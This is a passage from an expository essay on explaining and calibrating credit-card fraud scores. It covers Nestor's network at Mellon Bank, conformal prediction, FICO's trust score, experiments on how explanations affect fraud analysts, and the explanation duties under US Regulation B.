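where d is the distance from the new case to the centre and σ sets how quickly the value falls. The value is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far away. The output is a weighted sum of these values.

1. After training, the program measures the network's errors on cases with known answers.
2. For each hidden unit, it stores the typical size of the errors near that centre, s, and the number of cases there, n. A case counts more the closer it is to the centre.
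3. It calculates a margin of error for each unit, roughly 2s/√n.
4. For a new case, it averages the margins, giving most weight to the units with the highest values.
5. If even the highest value is low, for instance below 0.5, it warns that the case is unlike the training data.

If 20% of the cases near a centre are fraudulent, the typical error, s, is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The margin is 0.04 with 400 cases and 0.17 with 25, so the two accounts with the same output of 0.20 have ranges of 0.16 to 0.24 and 0.03 to 0.37. If the output comes from a sample with ten good accounts per fraud, the wider range corresponds to a probability of 0.03% to 0.6% in actual use. The margin applies to the share of fraud among similar accounts, and even if that share were exactly 20%, it would not show which accounts were fraudulent.

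The warning about unfamiliar cases would have helped with the customer the two-input network flagged, whose usual spending and spending today were both ten standard deviations above average. Suppose the nearest centre is two standard deviations above average on both inputs, and σ is 2. Then d² is 8² + 8², or 128, and the hidden unit's value is e^−32, which is practically zero. The analyst would see a warning to disregard the score.

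With 200 inputs, most accounts are far from every centre in some respect, so this method needs either a great many centres or fewer inputs. An unfamiliar account also isn't necessarily suspicious, and a thief who shops like an ordinary customer will look familiar.

### Nestor's network at Mellon Bank

HNC's rival Nestor also based its scores on similarity to past cases. Ghosh and Reilly of Nestor described the system in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994). The network's hidden units are prototypes, stored examples that each cover the region around it.

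Training begins with no prototypes. If no prototype of the right class covers a new example, the program stores that example as one. If a prototype of the wrong class covers it, the program shrinks that prototype's region. Where frauds and genuine transactions overlap, this shrinking could go on until the regions were tiny. Nestor's probabilistic version therefore also counts how many examples of each class fall within a region.

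The score is calculated from these counts. In a simplified example, a new transaction falls within two regions. One contains 40 training examples, 12 of them fraudulent, and the other contains 10, 6 of them fraudulent. Pooling them gives 18 frauds in 50, or a score of 0.36. An engineer can trace this score to its source more easily than one from a backpropagation network. But it's still a frequency in the training data, so it needs the same correction if fraud is more common in those data than in real transactions.

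A transaction outside every region has no counts, so the designer has to decide what score it gets. Richard and Lippmann found that one type of network built from local regions gave outputs near zero for such cases, whatever the true probability was. A fraud detector that did this would treat a completely new kind of theft as safe.

Ghosh and Reilly trained the network on a large sample of a card issuer's transactions that contained several types of fraud, such as lost and stolen cards, counterfeits and cards intercepted in the mail. They then tested it on all account activity in the following two months. The network found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the issuer's rules and made about a twentieth as many false alarms. Testing on all activity from a later period was realistic, but the size of the improvement depends partly on how poor the rules were, and the comparison came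 from the vendor.

American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that after Mellon Bank installed the system, the bank's investigators found four frauds a day, 28 times the earlier rate, and cut their follow-up calls to about 120. If that is a daily figure, the chance of fraud was only about 3% even among accounts suspicious enough for a call.

The evidence on losses is weaker. American Banker's *Mellon to fight fraud with neural network* reports that when Mellon agreed to buy the software, a vice president forecast that it would reduce fraud by 15% to 20% in the following year. The bank later forecast a 40% reduction for 1993. Colonial National Bank, a Falcon customer, claimed to have reduced losses from counterfeits and undelivered cards by "as much as 50%". Neither bank had a comparison group, and fraud could change a great deal without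 the software, as it did at Mellon in 1991, when it rose by 50%.

Outsiders couldn't check such claims. The statisticians Bolton and Hand observe that fraud researchers don't release their data and often censor their results, partly to avoid helping criminals. The published results for Mellon cover how many frauds the system found and how many false alarms it raised, but not whether 36% of transactions with a score of 0.36 were fraudulent.

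### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, produces a set of possible answers for each case. The sets are guaranteed to include the right answer at a rate the user selects, such as 90%, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

Suppose an issuer has the scores of 99 past frauds, and the tenth lowest is 0.35. If the next fraud comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among them, ten of which are below 0.35. So if the program includes "fraud" in the set whenever the score is at least 0.35, it will do so for 90% of frauds. The issuer does the same with 999 genuine accounts, and finds that "genuine" should stay in the set for scores up to 0.20. An account with a score of 0.1 then gets the answer "genuine", one with 0.6 gets "fraud", and one with 0.25 gets an empty set. If the limit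 for genuine accounts were above 0.35, scores between the two limits would get both answers.

Even with the guarantee, the share of accounts with the answer "fraud" that are fraudulent can be far below 90%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and 5% of the good ones also score at least 0.35. The program then gives the answer "fraud" for 90 fraudulent accounts and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of those answers are right.

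Mapaila and Senekane (2026) combine conformal prediction with LIME explanations in *Integrating Model Explainability and Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy Fraud Detection*. Their system explains only cases where the prediction set is empty or the model's probability is far from both 0 and 1, and sends these cases to an analyst. They used 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions, with 60% for training the models, 20% for setting the conformal limit and 20% for the final test.

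Unlike the issuer in the example above, they used a single limit for both classes. The set includes an answer if the model's probability for it is high enough, and they chose the limit so that 90% of all sets would contain the right answer. The better of their two models, XGBoost, produced these results on 1,272,524 test transactions, of which 1,643 were fraudulent:

| Result | Transactions |
|---|---|
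| Frauds missed by an ordinary yes-or-no decision | About 320 |
| Genuine transactions flagged by an ordinary decision | About 50 |
| Empty prediction sets | 126,234 |

The ordinary decisions were wrong fewer than 400 times, but the conformal program returned an empty set, which gives no answer, in 9.92% of cases. Mapaila and Senekane interpret the empty sets as cases in which the model lacks confidence, but their number follows largely from the 90% target. An empty set always counts as a miss, and the method adjusts the limit until about 10% of cases are misses. Because this model is almost never wrong, nearly all the misses must be empty sets. Even if the empty sets included every fraud, only one in 77 of them would be fraudulent.

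The limit must have been above roughly 0.997, because almost a tenth of genuine transactions fell below it even though the model gave them an average probability of about 0.9998 for the more likely answer. But one example in the paper has a fraud probability of 0.984 and the answer "fraud", when the stated rule should have produced an empty set. The example and the summary figures therefore can't both come from the procedure as the paper describes it.

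The 90% guarantee covers all transactions together, and only 0.13% of these are frauds. A program that always answered "genuine" would be right 99.87% of the time but never detect a fraud. Mapaila and Senekane acknowledge this limitation and suggest setting separate limits for each class, as in the example with 99 frauds.

Their calibration results show that a small average error can hide large errors when fraud is rare. They grouped transactions by stated probability of fraud and compared the probabilities in each group with the actual share of fraud. For XGBoost, the average gap, weighted by the number of transactions, was 0.0001, but the largest gap in any group was 0.20. The average is small mainly because almost all transactions belong to groups with hardly any fraud. A model that gave every transaction a probability of zero would have an average gap of 0.0013.

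They also use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread between the answers, to put the most uncertain cases first. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on the probability, so it is the same for a 20% fraud probability based on 400 similar accounts as for one based on 25. Their threshold of 0.5 selects transactions with a fraud probability between about 20% and 80%.

The test also left out changes in fraud over time. Conformal prediction requires new cases to come from the same mix as those used to set the limit, and randomly dividing simulated data ensures this. A real issuer has to set the limit with old frauds and apply it to new ones. If thieves change their methods so that half of all frauds score below 0.35, the program in the earlier example will include "fraud" for only half of them, although its stated rate will still be 90%. Mapaila and Senekane recommend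 monitoring the data for changes and resetting the limit regularly, but they haven't tested whether this preserves the guarantee. Ghosh and Reilly's test was more demanding in this respect because it used data from the following two months.

### FICO's trust score

FICO has introduced a "trust score" for its newer generative models, a language model for financial services and a model that analyses sequences of transactions. FICO calls the score a "risk-ranking of the reliability of the output". A ranking shows which of two answers is more reliable, but not how likely either is to be right.

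In FICO's example for the language model, a bank employee asks it questions while talking to a customer. Experts at the bank have already prepared "knowledge anchors", which define what the model should answer and how. A separate trust model removes words unrelated to the subject from both the question and the answer, converts each into a list of numbers and measures how close each is to the anchors. A short distance gives a high score.

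This distance measure resembles the warning about unfamiliar cases in Leonard, Kramer and Ungar's network, but it uses points chosen by experts as well as data. It can identify a question that the model wasn't built to answer. But an answer can be close to an anchor and still be wrong. If a customer owes $150 and the model gives $510, the wording and subject are the same, so the wrong answer may be about as close to the anchor as the right one.

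VentureBeat's *FICO's answer to AI risk* goes further than FICO's own definition and says that a high score means an answer is accurate in terms of its data coverage and isn't misleading. FICO says that the score reflects whether an output has enough statistical support, and it leaves each bank to decide what score is high enough. To decide, a bank would need to know how often answers at each score are wrong. It could find out by counting the mistakes in a sample of answers, just as an issuer calibrates a fraud score.

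## Whether explanations help fraud analysts decide

Explanations such as reason codes help a card issuer's fraud analysts only if they make decisions faster, more accurate or more consistent, meaning that two analysts reviewing the same account agree more often. An explanation can be convincing, or faithful (correctly describing the model's calculation), without having any of these effects.

The furniture buyer, for example, usually spends little but has spent $2,400 today. The screen gives "spending far above usual" as the main reason for the high score. The reason is faithful, because the network did respond to that contrast, and convincing, because thieves often spend this way. The analyst blocks the card. Without the reason, the analyst might have looked through the past week's transactions and noticed a $200 deposit at the same furniture shop.

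The reason given for the score, today's heavy spending, added no new evidence because the network had already used that spending to calculate the score. With training data like HNC's, this customer's score meant a 2.6% chance of fraud. If heavy spending is ten times as common among thieves as among legitimate cardholders, an analyst who counts it a second time will raise the estimate to 21%.

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a model's wrong advice. A reason that makes every alarm more convincing will increase over-reliance on false alarms. But an unfaithful reason can occasionally help, as the distant purchases in Titan's list might.

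### Results from the 1990s

No known test from the 1990s compared analysts' decisions with and without reason codes. The figures that banks and vendors gave to the press describe the performance of whole systems. Before Mellon Bank installed Nestor's network, the bank's computer flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. According to American Banker, investigators had up to 1,000 flagged transactions a day, made about 150 calls and found one fraud a week. The network flagged about 400 accounts a day, and the time an account stayed blocked before an investigator took it on fell from 11 days to two. These changes, and the rise in the number of frauds found, could have come from a better list of accounts, whether or not the screen showed any reasons.

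HNC's publicity also concerned the scores rather than analysts' decisions. American Banker's *Card Briefs* repeats the company's claim that a new scoring model in Falcon 4.0 dramatically improved the monitoring of transactions. FICO's later comparison with LIME didn't measure analysts' decisions either.

In the 1990s, researchers studied how people used explanations from expert systems. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that developers had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, an early medical expert system, without a theory of why users would benefit. They proposed measuring how explanations affected users' judgments separately from how they affected users' perceptions. The first experiment of this kind with fraud analysts came 25 years later.

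### Three analysts and 1,300 transactions

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who worked with an online retailer's fraud system. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The model had 111 inputs and was a variant of a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The transactions came from November 2019, and the researchers knew which had been fraudulent. They used only transactions with middling scores, which the retailer sent to analysts because the model was uncertain about them.

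The analysts approved or declined 200 transactions using only the payment details and history, then another 200 with the model's score added. In the last stage they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, with 300 transactions for each method. TreeInterpreter follows a case through every tree and credits each input with the changes in the fraud estimate at the branches that use it. The explanations from all three methods looked alike, listing six inputs in plain words, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

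| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Mean time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

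On the scale for agreement, 1 means that the analysts always agreed and 0 means that they agreed no more than chance would produce.

The score cut the analysts' decision time by a quarter but made them less accurate. Jesus and colleagues had selected the transactions so that about half were fraudulent, so approving every transaction would have been correct about half the time. With the score, the analysts did hardly better. One likely explanation is that a middling score contains little information about whether a purchase is fraudulent, yet still distracts analysts from more informative details.

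Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Even the fall from 62% with the data alone to 51% with the score was significant only at a lenient threshold (p = 0.08). No explanation brought accuracy back to 62%.

Analysts made the most consistent decisions with LIME, perhaps because its explanations were so repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 inputs, and one input appeared in 90% of the lists. But analysts who agreed with one another when using LIME still missed almost three-quarters of the frauds. The agreement figures rest on a small sample, since only about an eighth of the transactions were reviewed by all three analysts.

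After each explained case, the analysts rated the explanation. Of the three methods, they rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate with it. They were less likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster, and their decision times support this.

The conditions ran in a fixed order, so practice, tiredness and familiarity with the score could have affected the results. With only three analysts, one person's habits could also have made a large difference.

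### A test closer to the analysts' real work

Some of the same researchers joined others at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford to repeat the experiment under more realistic conditions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) used the same retailer, model and three analysts, but with transactions the analysts hadn't seen before. The fraud rate was 15%, the actual rate among reviewed cases. The analysts could also escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work.

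Each of seven conditions had 500 transactions. Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the "explanation" listed randomly chosen inputs. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. For a genuine $100 purchase, the researchers counted $100 for the sale and $300 for the customer's expected future business. Declining it cost $80, because they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost $300, which included the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more thieves. (The paper prints this last weight as −3, but its formula works only with +3.)

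| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
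| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts about 28 seconds faster. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers added 600 seconds for each one. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but lost revenue hardly changed because the analysts caught the same share of frauds. They improved only by declining genuine purchases less often, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud.

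Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly improve any measure of the decisions. The placebo explanations led to about the same losses as the real ones. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per review and TreeInterpreter by 14. For an issuer that reviews 400 accounts a day, SHAP would add nearly two hours of work.

The score and the explanations nevertheless made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the data alone and 24% with the score, and explanations added more than ten percentage points to that. They were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations, so they evidently noticed the difference in quality, even though it didn't affect their results. An issuer that asked its analysts whether reason codes helped would therefore have received a misleadingly positive answer.

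The analysts caught fewer frauds in every condition with an explanation, real or not, than with the score alone. This may be chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a difference of ten percentage points is seven or eight cases. The analysts may also have got into the habit of approving purchases, since the conditions again ran in sequence and the share approved rose from 72% in the first to 86% in the last. The experiment is too small to show whether explanations cause analysts to miss frauds.

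### Why the verdict changed

In 2021, the score made analysts' decisions worse and explanations appeared to undo part of that harm, whereas in 2024 the score did no harm and explanations only slowed analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues slightly overstate this contrast. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

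The new measure matters because, with 15% of purchases fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. But if all purchases had the same value, approving every one would lose 13.2% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

But the measure and the fraud rate don't explain the whole change. If the 2021 analysts had made mistakes at the same rates on purchases of equal value, with 15% fraud and the later study's costs, they would have lost 13.8% of revenue with the score alone and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The explanations would still have looked helpful. The biggest change was in how well analysts did with the score alone. They caught 25% of frauds in the earlier experiment and 49% in the later one, which left much less for an explanation to improve.

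The option to escalate may have helped, as may the analysts' experience with the score, a more familiar mix of cases, or luck. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show which one mattered. The placebos are the clearest improvement in the design. Without them, a benefit merely from having a list on the screen could be mistaken for a benefit of SHAP.

Both experiments involved the same three people and a model that wasn't a neural network. They covered only cases where the model's prediction was uncertain, whereas Falcon's analysts concentrated on the highest-scoring cases. The results are therefore weak evidence about Falcon's reason codes, but they show that analysts can like an explanation without making better decisions.

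In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. Titan's table comes closer to this than SHAP does, although it stores the scores of past cases, not analysts' decisions about them. The interviewed analysts also suggested rearranging the screen so that the explanation led them to the relevant transactions and saved them time.

### Explanations written by language models

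Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing the list of reasons with a written account of the case. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for card fraud that carries out steps of the investigation and writes a report. Tan (*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, 2025) gives a language model the most important facts about a transaction, along with similar past cases and their outcomes. This brought its fraud detection much closer to that of specialised models, though it still lagged behind. Tan sees the model's written rationales as an aid to analysts, but a detection score doesn't measure whether the rationales help them.

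A common arrangement keeps the specialised model and uses the language model only to turn its reasons into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) does this for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The language model receives the ten inputs SHAP ranks highest and writes a narrative for the investigator. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each text rated the narratives for 20 alerts on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, 3.50 for linking the data to a plausible kind of mule activity, and 2.90 for covering the signals an analyst would expect.

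All 20 alerts were confirmed cases, so the ratings don't show how the narratives would read when the customer is innocent. Good prose could do the most harm in those cases, because a language model can write a believable story even if SHAP's list points to the wrong input, and an analyst will find a story harder to doubt than a list of numbers.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested language models on fraudulent company accounts. Several models classified the cases well, but their explanations of what had distorted the profits shared little wording with the reference explanations. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.249 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. This is a crude test, since a correct explanation can use different words.

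The effect of explanations on people's decisions is the more important question, and the first results are discouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared participants who saw only an AI's prediction with others who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Those with explanations followed the AI more often, but the increase was mostly in cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't change. They also took longest with the most persuasive explanations. The finding about wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing, but it is what the furniture example would lead us to expect.

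Many people may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared 283 online participants who saw either no explanation or one in the form of highlighted data, text or a bar chart. Half of their final decisions took less than six seconds. An analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear has a similar incentive to hurry.

Professional habits can offer some protection. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied analysts who judge whether the same offender committed several crimes. They often checked the AI's suggestions against the table of offenders' behaviour they had used before they had the tool, and the researchers recommend building that table into the software. Analysts using Falcon could make a similar check against its list of recent transactions.

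An issuer could measure over-reliance directly by recording the analyst's judgment before and after the explanation appears. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counts these changes of judgment for cybersecurity alerts. The count is informative only if the issuer later learns which alerts were real, because an analyst can change a right answer to a wrong one.

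### Deciding which cases a person sees

An issuer can also improve decisions by choosing more carefully which purchases analysts review. The retailer in both experiments used the model's score for this, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its system approved purchases below 500 and declined those above 617. Analysts reviewed the rest, along with some others that the retailer's own rules picked out. The system decided about 85% of purchases without an analyst. An online shop can hold an order for review, which isn't practical when a customer is waiting at a till.

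The right limits depend on the costs. Suppose that for a $100 purchase, a missed fraud costs $300 and a false alarm costs $80, as in the 2024 study, and that a review costs $5. If p is the probability of fraud, approving the purchase costs an average of 300p dollars and declining it costs an average of 80(1 − p) dollars. The two are equal when p is about 21%.

An analyst who never made a mistake would be worth consulting whenever p was between about 2% and 94%. But suppose the analyst catches 49% of frauds and wrongly declines 12% of genuine purchases, as the real analysts did with the score alone. The average cost of a review is then

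5 + 0.51 × 300p + 0.12 × 80(1 − p)

and this is the cheapest choice only when p is between about 9% and 29%. For a $20 purchase, the review still costs $5 but the other amounts shrink to a fifth, and a review is never worthwhile. A fixed score band that ignores the amount therefore wastes analysts' time on small purchases.

Analysts also differ in skill, and a program can take this into account. Computer scientists call the general method learning to defer. The program estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake, then gives the case to whoever has the lowest expected cost, which may be the model itself. Suppose Analyst A catches 70% of frauds but declines 20% of genuine purchases, while Analyst B catches 50% and declines only 5%. For $100 purchases, the expected costs are these:

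| Probability of fraud | Approve automatically | Decline automatically | Analyst A | Analyst B | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.00 | $78.40 | $22.48 | $11.92 | Approve |
| 10% | $30.00 | $72.00 | $28.40 | $23.60 | Analyst B |
| 30% | $90.00 | $56.00 | $43.20 | $52.80 | Analyst A |
| 60% | $180.00 | $32.00 | $65.40 | $96.60 | Decline |

Analyst B is the better choice when most cases are genuine, and analyst A when fraud is more likely. A fuller system would estimate each analyst's skill separately for different kinds of fraud and limit how many cases each receives in a day.

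The calculation needs calibrated probabilities, because an uncorrected network output of 0.3 could send a purchase to Analyst A when the real chance of fraud was well under 1%. It also sends analysts the cases that the model's score can't settle, where the score, and therefore any explanation of it, is least likely to help them.

The analysts' skills are harder to estimate than they appear from the table. When an analyst approves a fraud, the cardholder usually complains and the mistake comes to light, but a customer whose genuine purchase is declined may shop elsewhere without the retailer ever learning of the mistake. A program trained on such records would rate Analyst A too highly. To correct this, the retailer could call the customers behind a random sample of declined purchases, or let a few of those purchases through and accept the losses.

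## Who was entitled to an explanation

A customer whose card was declined at a till usually learned only that the purchase hadn't gone through. If the issuer ran Falcon, a fraud analyst might see the reasons for the high fraud score, but the customer couldn't. US law had required lenders since the 1970s to give reasons to people they turned down for credit, but this duty didn't cover most refused purchases.

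### What each audience could see

A system is transparent to a group of people if they can find out how it reaches its decisions and how often it is wrong. Falcon was fairly transparent to some groups and closed to others:

| Audience | What a reason code gave them | What else they could learn | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analyst | About three factors behind one score | The score, the cutoff and the account's recent transactions | The weights, the training data and the size of each factor's effect |
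| Issuer | The same factors for every flagged account | Its own fraud losses, detection rate and false alarms | How the network combined its inputs |
| Cardholder | Nothing, unless an employee passed it on | That the purchase had failed | The score, the cutoff and the error rates |
| Regulator | Little, because each code concerns a single case | Whatever the bank could supply on request | Anything the vendor kept from the bank |
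| Public | Nothing | The patents and the company's publicity | The weights, the data, the cutoffs and any independent count of errors |

Reason codes therefore went to the people who already knew most about the account. They also couldn't replace the information in the last column. With training data like HNC's, 974 of every 1,000 accounts that scored 0.73 would be genuine, and all 1,000 could have the same accurate reason, "spending far above usual". An analyst can check this reason against one account, but a regulator has to count outcomes to find out how many customers the issuer stops by mistake.

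### Published methods and private models

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing how the invention works. HNC's patents disclose Levey's formulas, the ratio of good to fraudulent accounts in Falcon's training data and the layout of the analyst's screens, among other things. An engineer who reads Levey's patent can apply his method to a new network, as the examples with two inputs do, but can't use the patent to check a Falcon score, because HNC's patents omit the weights of the networks that banks used.

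HNC had little reason to patent the weights. It replaced its models regularly, so published weights would soon have been out of date, and thieves could have used them to test purchases in advance. A company can instead protect such material as a trade secret for as long as it stays secret.

Levey later wrote for IPWatchdog about a dispute over such secrets. A Texas jury had awarded the property-data company HouseCanary more than $700 million after finding that another company, Amrock, had misappropriated secrets about computer models that estimate house prices. Levey, who had built similar models before law school, called the verdict outrageous and nearly impossible to justify. An appeals court later ordered a new trial. With sums like these at stake, a vendor has a strong financial reason to disclose as little as possible about a trained model, regardless of what it has published about the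 method.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. The 1976 amendments also require lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Federal Reserve administered it in the 1990s, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers it now.

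The duty has two main purposes, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know that they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records.

Under the CFPB's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's notice must disclose the principal reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

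Lenders could meet this duty easily with a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and approves those whose total reaches a pass mark. A common way to choose which reasons to give is to subtract the applicant's points for each factor from the maximum possible, then report the factors with the largest gaps. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax call this method an industry standard in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*.

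The official comments instead give two methods that compare the applicant with an average. One uses the average points of all applicants, and the other uses the average of those who passed with little or nothing to spare. Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 90, and an applicant scores 65:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Below the maximum | Below the average of all applicants | Below the average of those who barely passed |
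|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Time at address | 10 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 25 | 15 | 12 |

Each method puts a different factor first. The lender could report all three factors, but if the scorecard had 15, the method would determine which ones the applicant never saw. The comments also accept any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either average. If order mattered, ranking factors by points below the maximum would fail that condition for this applicant, although even the two accepted methods give different orders. None of the three lists shows the applicant that 25 points were missing.

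### Levey's applicant as a refusal

Levey's method of replacing an input with its average extends one of the accepted calculations to neural networks. If a scorecard's points rise in a straight line with each input, a factor's contribution to a refusal is exactly its shortfall in points from the average of all applicants. For the applicant above, the contributions would be 20, 15 and 12.

Levey mentions the legal duty in his patent, and it probably explains why a loan was a natural example for him. Although his applicant was approved, the published figures show what a refusal notice might have contained. The network's output was about 0.13, assuming a threshold of 0. If the lender had required 0.2, it would have refused the loan, and every contribution would have changed sign. The short credit history, which had weakened the approval at −49.7, would have supported the refusal at +49.7. No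 other factor supporting the refusal would have reached Levey's significance threshold of 20, so the lender could have given "length of credit history" as the only reason.

That notice would probably have been accurate, but the same method could break the rule in other cases. Levey's program might leave out a principal reason if two serious faults overlapped, and the comments don't allow a lender to do that. Titan's table could also break the rule, by naming a factor that made no difference to the decision.

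Levey's idea of a conclusion also applies to a part of the comments that he doesn't discuss. When an application lacks information that the applicant could provide, the lender can refuse it as incomplete only if the remaining data are insufficient for a credit decision. If the lender has enough data and refuses, it must give the real reasons. The comments don't define "sufficient". Levey's output bounds provide an exact test, by which the data are sufficient if no possible value of the missing facts could turn the refusal into an approval. His program could also rank those facts to show the lender what to ask for.

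The comments distinguish the reasons for a score from the reasons for a decision. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that uses a credit score to report the main factors behind the score, but reporting them doesn't satisfy the duty to explain a refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from the employee's review. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from both the score and the review.

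Fraud analysts usually combine a score with their own judgment. For example, an account gets a high score because of heavy spending, and the analyst blocks the card because the customer failed a security question on the telephone. Under the rules for credit, Falcon's reason codes alone wouldn't have explained that decision.

### Refused purchases

Fraud decisions on purchases mostly fall outside these rules. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action* quotes the definition in Regulation B, which covers three kinds of action:

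- refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested in an application
- closing an account or making its terms worse, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of that class
- refusing an application for a higher credit limit

One of the exclusions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) is a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms or denying an application for more credit. If an action meets both the definition and an exclusion, the exclusion prevails.

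Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a refusal at the point of sale isn't adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, such as "excessive use of a credit card in a short period of time". Banks checked for this pattern with their older rules, which counted transactions in a day. Refusals because of expired cards, purchases above the credit limit or breakdowns in the authorisation system aren't adverse action either.

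The furniture buyer whose genuine purchase scored 0.73 therefore has no right under Regulation B to know why the bank declined the card. If the same bank turns someone down for a new card with a $500 limit, that person does have a right to specific reasons, and the bank generally has 30 days from a complete application to notify them of its decision. The right to reasons doesn't depend on how much harm the refusal causes or how complicated the model is.

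Nor does suspicion of fraud always remove the duty. Suppose the bank responds to the furniture purchase in one of these ways:

| What the bank does | Does Regulation B appear to require a notice? |
|---|---|
| Refuses the purchase, then approves it after a call | No |
| Replaces the card and keeps the account on the same terms | No |
| Cuts this customer's credit limit | Yes |
| Closes this customer's account | Yes, unless the account is in default, delinquent or inactive |
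| Refuses a new application because it suspects a false identity | Yes |

The exclusion has practical advantages, since an issuer has seconds to answer a shop and a telephone call can often settle the question before a letter could arrive. But it also removes a safeguard against errors in customer records. If Falcon's record for a customer contains an old ZIP code, the network may treat ordinary local purchases as distant ones. A refused loan applicant who receives an accurate reason can find such a mistake, but a cardholder who receives none may just use another card, and the old ZIP code may stay in the record.

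### Complex models and the CFPB's withdrawn guidance

Levey wrote his patent when neural networks were new to lending. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is so complicated that the lender can't identify the reasons for a refusal. It reasoned that the law applies to every credit decision regardless of the technology, so a lender can't defend itself by arguing that it doesn't understand its own method.

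The circular also treats explanations that a lender computes after the decision as approximations. Lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which according to the circular may be impossible with less interpretable models. This concern is close to Rudin's objection to black boxes, and both apply better to LIME than to Levey's contributions. The difficulty with Levey's method is whether what it computes identifies the principal reasons for the decision.

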